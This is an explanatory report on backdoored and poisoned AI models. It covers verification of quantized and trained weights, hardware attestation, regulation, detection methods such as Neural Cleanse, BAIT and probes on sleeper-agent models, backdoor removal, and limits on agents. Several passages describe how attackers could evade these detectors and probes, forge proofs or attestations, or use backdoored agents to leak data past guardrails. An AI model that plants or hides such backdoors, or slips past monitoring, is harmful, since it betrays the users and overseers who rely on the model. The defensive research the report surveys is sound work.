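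A model can pass every check of its origin and still have a backdoor if an honest lab trained it on poisoned data. The published files are the ones the lab meant to release, the lab signed them, the training platform recorded the run correctly, and the bill of materials lists the right dataset. These records become useful only when someone discovers the poison and needs to know which models it affected.

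### Compressed copies

Catching a swapped file also depends on users running the file the lab signed, and many don't. People who run a language model on their own computer often download a compressed copy in the GGUF format, usually from a third party. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature doesn't show that the copy was faithfully compressed from the original. To check that, a user has to repeat the compression and compare hashes.

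Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None included enough information to repeat the compression without guesswork. The original weights and the calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) were available for up to 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a record of the software build that did the compressing, including the compiler and its settings. The format has no field for this record, so it is a little harsh to count every repository as failing. Liu and Tsai reproduced at least three of the files by trying likely settings.

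Compiler settings matter because they can change when a computer rounds. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 0 for 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 if it rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, but 0.0001 if it does both operations in one step and rounds at the end. Some processors and compilers combine the steps and others don't, and a tiny difference can make the compression program choose a different scale for a whole block of weights.

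Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce compressed models from four repositories by one publisher. Using only the published instructions, they reproduced none of the four files of the most common compressed type. Once they supplied the missing compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one kind of processor and five on another. Turning off the combined step made results match across the tested processors, with no measurable loss of quality. When they recomputed the calibration data from the same text, the numbers came out slightly different, and 141 of the 335 tables of weights in the compressed model changed. Publishers therefore have to release the calibration file itself, with a hash.

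Without an exact match, a checker has to decide how much difference to accept as innocent. In these tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random without exceeding honest variation, and the statistical test missed a carefully targeted change. Even an exact match doesn't rule out a backdoor in the original model. If compression activates that backdoor, as in the attacks by Zhan and colleagues, an honest compression will reproduce it perfectly.

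### Checking the training itself

A customer who doubts the trainer could ask for proof that the weights came from the agreed code and data. The simplest proof is to train the model again and compare the weights. Training involves far more arithmetic than compression, so rounding differences build up, and two honest runs on different processors usually end with different weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed these differences by having the trainer compute at higher precision, round the results and record the rounding decisions that were close. An auditor with a different graphics processor then reproduced models of up to 117 million weights exactly. This check requires paying for a second training run, which the insurer could afford for its classifier but not for the base model.

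A training transcript spreads the cost more thinly. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues had the trainer save the weights every k steps, along with a list of the data used. The checker starts from a saved θᵢ, repeats the next k steps to get θ′, and accepts the segment if

‖θ′ − θᵢ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ

where δ allows for rounding. The checker repeats only some of the segments, which makes the check much cheaper than retraining. The tolerance gives a cheat some room, however. A trainer who shifts the weights by δ in the same direction in each of 1,000 segments could move them by as much as 1,000δ, if later training doesn't undo the shifts. The largest network in the original tests was ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In 2023 a group that included several of the method's inventors published cheap ways to forge transcripts, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently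 More Broken Than You Think*, and concluded that nobody could yet prove such a scheme secure.

With a cryptographic proof, the customer can check a model without repeating any training or setting a tolerance. The trainer commits to a dataset and produces a short proof that the agreed program turned it into these weights, without revealing the dataset or the weights. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues did this for an image classifier with 10 million weights. The customer could check the proof in 130 milliseconds, but the trainer needed about 15 minutes for every training step on a batch of 16 pictures. At that rate, three passes through the insurer's 20,000 letters in batches of 16 would take 3,750 steps and about 39 days of proving, even for a network much smaller than the insurer's.

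Hardware attestation is far faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Erfan and colleagues mention several systems that apply this to AI, including AICert, which ties the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model, and Atlas, which combines sealed hardware with public logs. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries to language models of up to 70 billion weights on NVIDIA processors. That figure is for answering queries, and training spread over many processors may slow down more.

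The customer has to trust the chip and whoever has physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the secret keys that sign these statements, using equipment that costs less than $1,000 and attaches to a server's memory. Anyone with such a key can attest to a training run that never happened. A dishonest training firm owns its servers, so it is well placed to try this. A customer would be safer if the training ran at a cloud company with no interest in the result.

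None of these methods would notice poison in the agreed dataset.

### What governments ask for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends that organisations track where their data came from in a signed record that nobody can rewrite, check hashes when they store or move data, and sign legitimate changes. It also warns about expired links and badly timed snapshots, the two weaknesses that Carlini and colleagues had found. The advice isn't binding, and it helps more with keeping good data intact than with recognising data that were bad from the start. In August 2025 CISA also proposed that every software bill of materials include a hash of each component, so that users can check that the component they have is the one listed.

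The EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (manipulation of the pre-trained components used in training). The article doesn't prescribe hashes, signatures or any other technique. Its reference to third parties fits an outsider who tampers with a public base model better than a provider who plants a backdoor in its own product.

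The insurer's letter classifier would probably not count as high-risk, but a model that sets prices for life or health insurance would. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

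## Finding and removing a backdoor

Since no record of a model's origin can rule out poisoned training data, a defender may still have to search the model itself for a backdoor. Ordinary tests won't reveal one unless they happen to include the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. There are too many possible triggers to try them all. BERT, a small language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words and word fragments), which allows about 930 million triggers of two tokens and more than 10²² of five.

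Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can work on every model. But simpler backdoors often leave traces that a defender can look for.

### Reconstructing the trigger

One way to find a backdoor is to reconstruct its trigger from the model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) does this for image classifiers. For each label, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every picture. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. For example, a small sticker is enough to make a backdoored classifier read every traffic sign as a speed limit, but an attacker would have to change a large part of each picture to fool a clean one.

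The patch has a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)·xᵢ + mᵢ·Δᵢ

For each label t, the defender solves

minimise over m and Δ: [ the average of L(θ; x′, t) over clean pictures ] + λ·Σ|mᵢ|

The first term is small when patched pictures get the label t, and the second is small when the patch covers few pixels. The team adjusted λ during the search so that the patch worked on more than 99% of the pictures. The weights stay fixed, as they do when an attacker makes an adversarial example, but the same patch has to work on nearly every picture.

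The defender then has to decide which patches are unusually small. Suppose five labels need patches of 20, 90, 100, 105 and 120 pixels. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 20, and their median is 10. The team divided each distance by 1.4826 times the median distance, which gives a score roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations. They flagged any small patch that scored above 2, so they would flag the first label's patch, which scores 80 / 14.8, or 5.4.

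All six backdoored models in the experiments scored above 3, and their clean versions scored below 2. The defender needed the weights and some correctly labelled pictures, but did not need to know the trigger. The method also flagged some innocent labels in two of the backdoored models, including 23 of the 1,283 people in a face classifier. Six models are too few to estimate how often the method would flag a clean model.

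An attacker can avoid this test by breaking its assumptions. On traffic signs, it failed once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture, or once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. A trigger that works only on stop signs would force the defender to check every pair of labels, which takes 1,806 searches instead of 43. Searching the 1,283 faces already took 5.2 hours, although a shortcut reduced this to 1.3. The insurer would instead have too few labels, because with four categories it could compare each patch with only three others.

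### When the input and output are text

This method fits language models poorly, partly because a search can't change a word by a tiny amount. TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, produced several ways around this. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe one called DBS, which replaces the unknown word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. If eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i, and zᵢ is an adjustable score, the mixture is

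e = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T sets how evenly the weights are spread. With two words that score 2 and 1, the weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1, but the first word gets more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. A high temperature makes the search smooth but may leave it on a blend that matches no real word, while the search gives real words at a low temperature but easily gets stuck. DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it during the search. PICCOLO, a related TrojAI method, reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models, roughly half of them backdoored. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

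PICCOLO's models mostly did narrow tasks such as classifying reviews as positive or negative. A chat model can produce any text, so the defender has no short list of labels to check and would have to guess the planted response as well as the trigger. TrojAI's BAIT searches only for the response. Once a backdoored model has produced the first word of a planted sentence, it tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each word in the vocabulary to the end of a range of ordinary prompts and checks whether the continuation stays unusually probable whatever the prompt. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, it had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and the response together.

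BAIT depends on the backdoor producing a fixed response. A model backdoored to write insecure code or comply with harmful requests produces different text each time, so there may be no fixed response for BAIT to find.

The trigger may not be a fixed string. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several words to appear together, and others that respond to a topic or a style of writing. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one whose trigger consists of small strings scattered across a conversation. But the defender may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off the backdoors it tested, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. An attacker can make inexact triggers less likely to work by training the model to behave normally when only part of the trigger is present.

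### Letting the model repeat its training data

Microsoft's 2026 *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract memorised poisoned examples from the suspect model, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention (the part of the calculation that sets how much each word influences the others). The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, or to retrain anything.

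In a test on six models that had learned to write insecure code, which is a harder case than a fixed response, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The scanner mainly targets fixed triggers, and could miss a trigger that varies or one for which the attacker trained the model to ignore near matches.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model will produce poisoned text without a prompt. Only one of the 512 short texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. At that rate, a defender would need about 5,000 texts to get ten related ones. However, the trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, not the kind of fixed string the scanner was built to find, and the paper proposes a rival method. That method ranked the related text second of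 the 512, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

### Training a classifier to judge models

A defender can detect backdoors without looking for a trigger by training many clean and backdoored models, then training a classifier to tell them apart. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) fed the same artificial pictures to every image model and used the outputs to classify each as clean or backdoored. Other detectors are fast because they examine statistics of the weights and don't need to run the model.

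These detectors work best on models similar to the ones they learned from. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis did well on small models when the defender had reference models for comparison, but got worse as models grew. Many detectors built for image classifiers did poorly when TrojAI's testers ran them on image classifiers from another round of the competition. The insurer would need a large collection of letter classifiers with realistic backdoors, and would have to guess what kind of backdoor an attacker might use.

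### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. Let h be the list of these numbers at one layer. The defender computes v, the average of h over inputs that set off the bad behaviour minus its average over normal inputs. The defender then scores each new input by v·h and flags it if the score is high.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, probes on such models detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99. The probes worked even when built from generic contrasting pairs of examples that didn't include the trigger, so the defender didn't need to know the trigger.

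The result may depend on how the researchers planted the backdoors. Training a model to switch between two kinds of behaviour could create an unusually clear internal signal, and an attacker could train a model to avoid a known probe. TrojAI's testers built probes for 40 language models with 7 billion weights each and found that small differences in training affected the results. The best probe had an average AUC of 0.998 when the attacker had trained the planted response to come immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The testers built their probes using the real trigger, which a defender wouldn't have.

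*Defense Against LLM Backdoors* found that adding a backdoor's trigger to a harmful request made the request look harmless in the model's internal activity. A probe built to recognise harmful requests, rather than triggers, might therefore miss it.

Probes also detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. They can stop a planted action in a running model, but a buyer can't use them to confirm that a model has no backdoor.

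### The state of detection

The reported results are hard to compare because the defenders started with different knowledge.

| Method | Models tested | What the defender had | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | Six backdoored image classifiers and their clean versions | Weights, clean pictures | Classified every model correctly |
| PICCOLO | 3,839 text models | Weights, sample sentences | AUC about 0.9 |
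| BAIT | 125 language models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights | Probabilities of next words, ordinary prompts | AUC 0.98 |
| TrojAI's probes | 40 language models with 7 billion weights | The real trigger | Average AUC 0.935 |
| Trigger in the Haystack | Six models that write insecure code | The model, but neither trigger nor behaviour | Working trigger for most |

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach. In most rounds, the best reconstruction method had an AUC above 0.9, though the best one reached only 0.71 on network traffic classifiers. In the programme's 2024 round on language models, two teams' reconstruction methods scored a perfect 1.00. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call large language models an unsolved "security crisis" and say subtle triggers make traditional detection computationally infeasible.

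These statements are compatible, because the 2024 round used fixed triggers and fixed responses, and included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need one that reliable. The testers later ran the four top detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on a dozen models that had missed this cut-off. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors made less difference in an earlier round on question-answering models, where the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. TrojAI also didn't test models much larger than 7 billion weights, reasoning models or AI agents.

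Detectors can also flag a clean model. A classifier may learn that grass means a cow, because most photographs of cows include grass, and a patch of grass then works much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these accidental triggers "natural" trojans, and they often set off detectors. An attacker may be able to exploit one, so the alarm can be useful, but it doesn't show that somebody tampered with the model.

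### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 published model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it will flag about 100 clean ones and, on average, 0.9 backdoored ones. The share of flags that are right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 112. In a test where half the models have backdoors, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. The real share on public hubs is surely much closer to the first figure than to a half.

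For half the flagged models to actually contain a backdoor, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 30,000 clean models tested without a false alarm. A detector that raises none on 100 clean models could still have a rate of 3%. An AUC can't replace this test because it doesn't give the false-alarm rate at the threshold a defender would use.

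Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged models would raise the share of correct flags to about 45% if the two detectors made independent mistakes. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a natural trojan could set off both.

False alarms are a minor problem for the insurer, since it can choose another base model. They are a serious problem for a hub, which would have about 20,000 false alarms to investigate among two million models.

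### Removing the backdoor

A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can train the model to ignore it, which is called unlearning. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training pictures (or all of them, for the smallest dataset), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those without changing their labels, and trained each model on the resulting set for one pass. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on clean pictures alone.

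| Model | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 98.5%, 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 96.5%, 92.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 95.7%, 97.4% |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 70.8%, 79.2% |
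| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4%, 78.8% |

Fine-tuning on clean data barely affected the first four backdoors, which came from training on poisoned pictures. It worked against the last two, whose makers had tied the trigger to a few specific units, apparently because the fine-tuning reset those units.

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor by pruning, which means deleting units from the network. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can delete the units that are least active on clean inputs, but this quickly lowered the accuracy of the traffic-sign model. A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can delete the units that respond to it most. Deleting 30% of the units in one layer this way cut the attack's success rate on traffic signs to almost zero and lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points.

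The same treatment gave a misleading result on the face model with the square trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87% of the time. A real defender could have tested only the reconstructed trigger, and so would have concluded that the repair had mostly worked.

Selective Amnesia, a TrojAI method, removes a backdoor without needing its trigger. It trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until the model forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labeled examples.

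TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity. If A is the attack success rate and C is the accuracy on clean inputs, it is

fidelity = (A before − A after) / A before × (C after / C before)

For a clean model, only the second part of the score counts. Unlearning on the traffic signs in the table would score 0.96. In a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52 and left clean models only 51% accurate. Most flagged models would be clean, so a defender who repaired every flagged model would mostly damage good ones. A method that corrects the model's internal activity as it runs scored 0.97, but its developers had trained it on 288 classifiers for the same kind of task, half of them with known backdoors.

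Removal is less certain for language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke their internal activity into features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, while turning off certain other features did suppress it. A defender who finds the features that detect a trigger may therefore still not know which ones to remove.

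Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. The methods they tested can weaken one, but a defender can't be certain that nothing is left. If a clean model of similar quality exists, replacing the suspect model is safer than repairing it.

### A guarantee from voting

Attackers who study a detector or a repair method can often design a backdoor that evades it. Developers who train their own models can instead get a guarantee against backdoors, provided the attacker controls only a limited number of training examples. They split the data into, say, 1,000 separate parts, using a hash of each example to choose its part. They then train one model on each part and have the models vote on every input.

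A planted example ends up in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model and change only one vote. If N₁ models vote for the winner and N₂ for the runner-up, then r changed votes can at worst produce N₁ − r against N₂ + r. The winner is therefore safe if

r < (N₁ − N₂) / 2

If a two-way vote is 751 to 249, 250 poisoned examples can at most narrow it to 501 to 499, which leaves the answer unchanged. A 251st could produce a tie. This holds for any trigger, and the developer doesn't have to find it. The guarantee is only that the poison didn't change the answer, which may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the poison.

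The insurer couldn't use 1,000 parts, because each model would get only 20 letters. With 50 parts, each would get 400. An answer would then be guaranteed to withstand 20 planted letters only if at least 46 of the 50 models agreed on it. An attacker who rewrites an existing letter may affect two models, because the new text can put the letter in a different part. If all 50 models started from the same tampered base model, its backdoor could change every vote.

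The method requires far too much text and computation for pretraining. If a developer split the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model into 1,000 parts, each part would be enough, at the same ratio of text to weights, for a model with only 13 million weights. Models that small would be nearly useless as chatbots, and voting wouldn't make up for what none of them had learned. Training 1,000 full-sized models would take 260 trillion tokens of separate text and 1,000 times the computation, and the developer would then have to run all of them for every word of every answer. Even a unanimous vote would withstand at most 499 poisoned documents, and Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 in their main experiments.

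### Limiting what the model can do

If nobody finds the backdoor, the damage depends on what the owner allows the model to do. The insurer could require a person to approve every payment above a certain amount, and have staff check a random 5% of the letters that the classifier files as routine claims. If a fraudster sends 40 letters with the trigger, staff have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of checking at least one. The insurer will still pay some fraudulent claims before anyone notices. But a letter that staff catch gives the insurer an input that contains the trigger, which defenders usually lack.

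AI agents need tighter limits because they can act on other systems. Some developers add a guardrail, a second model that checks the agent's inputs and actions. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, and none stopped their backdoored agents from leaking data. Agents have legitimate reasons to send data to other services, so an action often looks harmful only to someone who knows the context.

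Limits outside the model can work even when a harmful request goes unrecognised. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) recommends letting an agent contact only approved addresses, planting decoy secrets that no legitimate process would use, and logging the agent's network requests. The list of approved addresses needs upkeep and will sometimes block work that should be allowed.

Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent without unrestricted internet access could still delete data, change permissions or email confidential material through an approved service. The owner can apply least privilege to these powers too, removing those the agent doesn't need and requiring a person to confirm each use of the rest.
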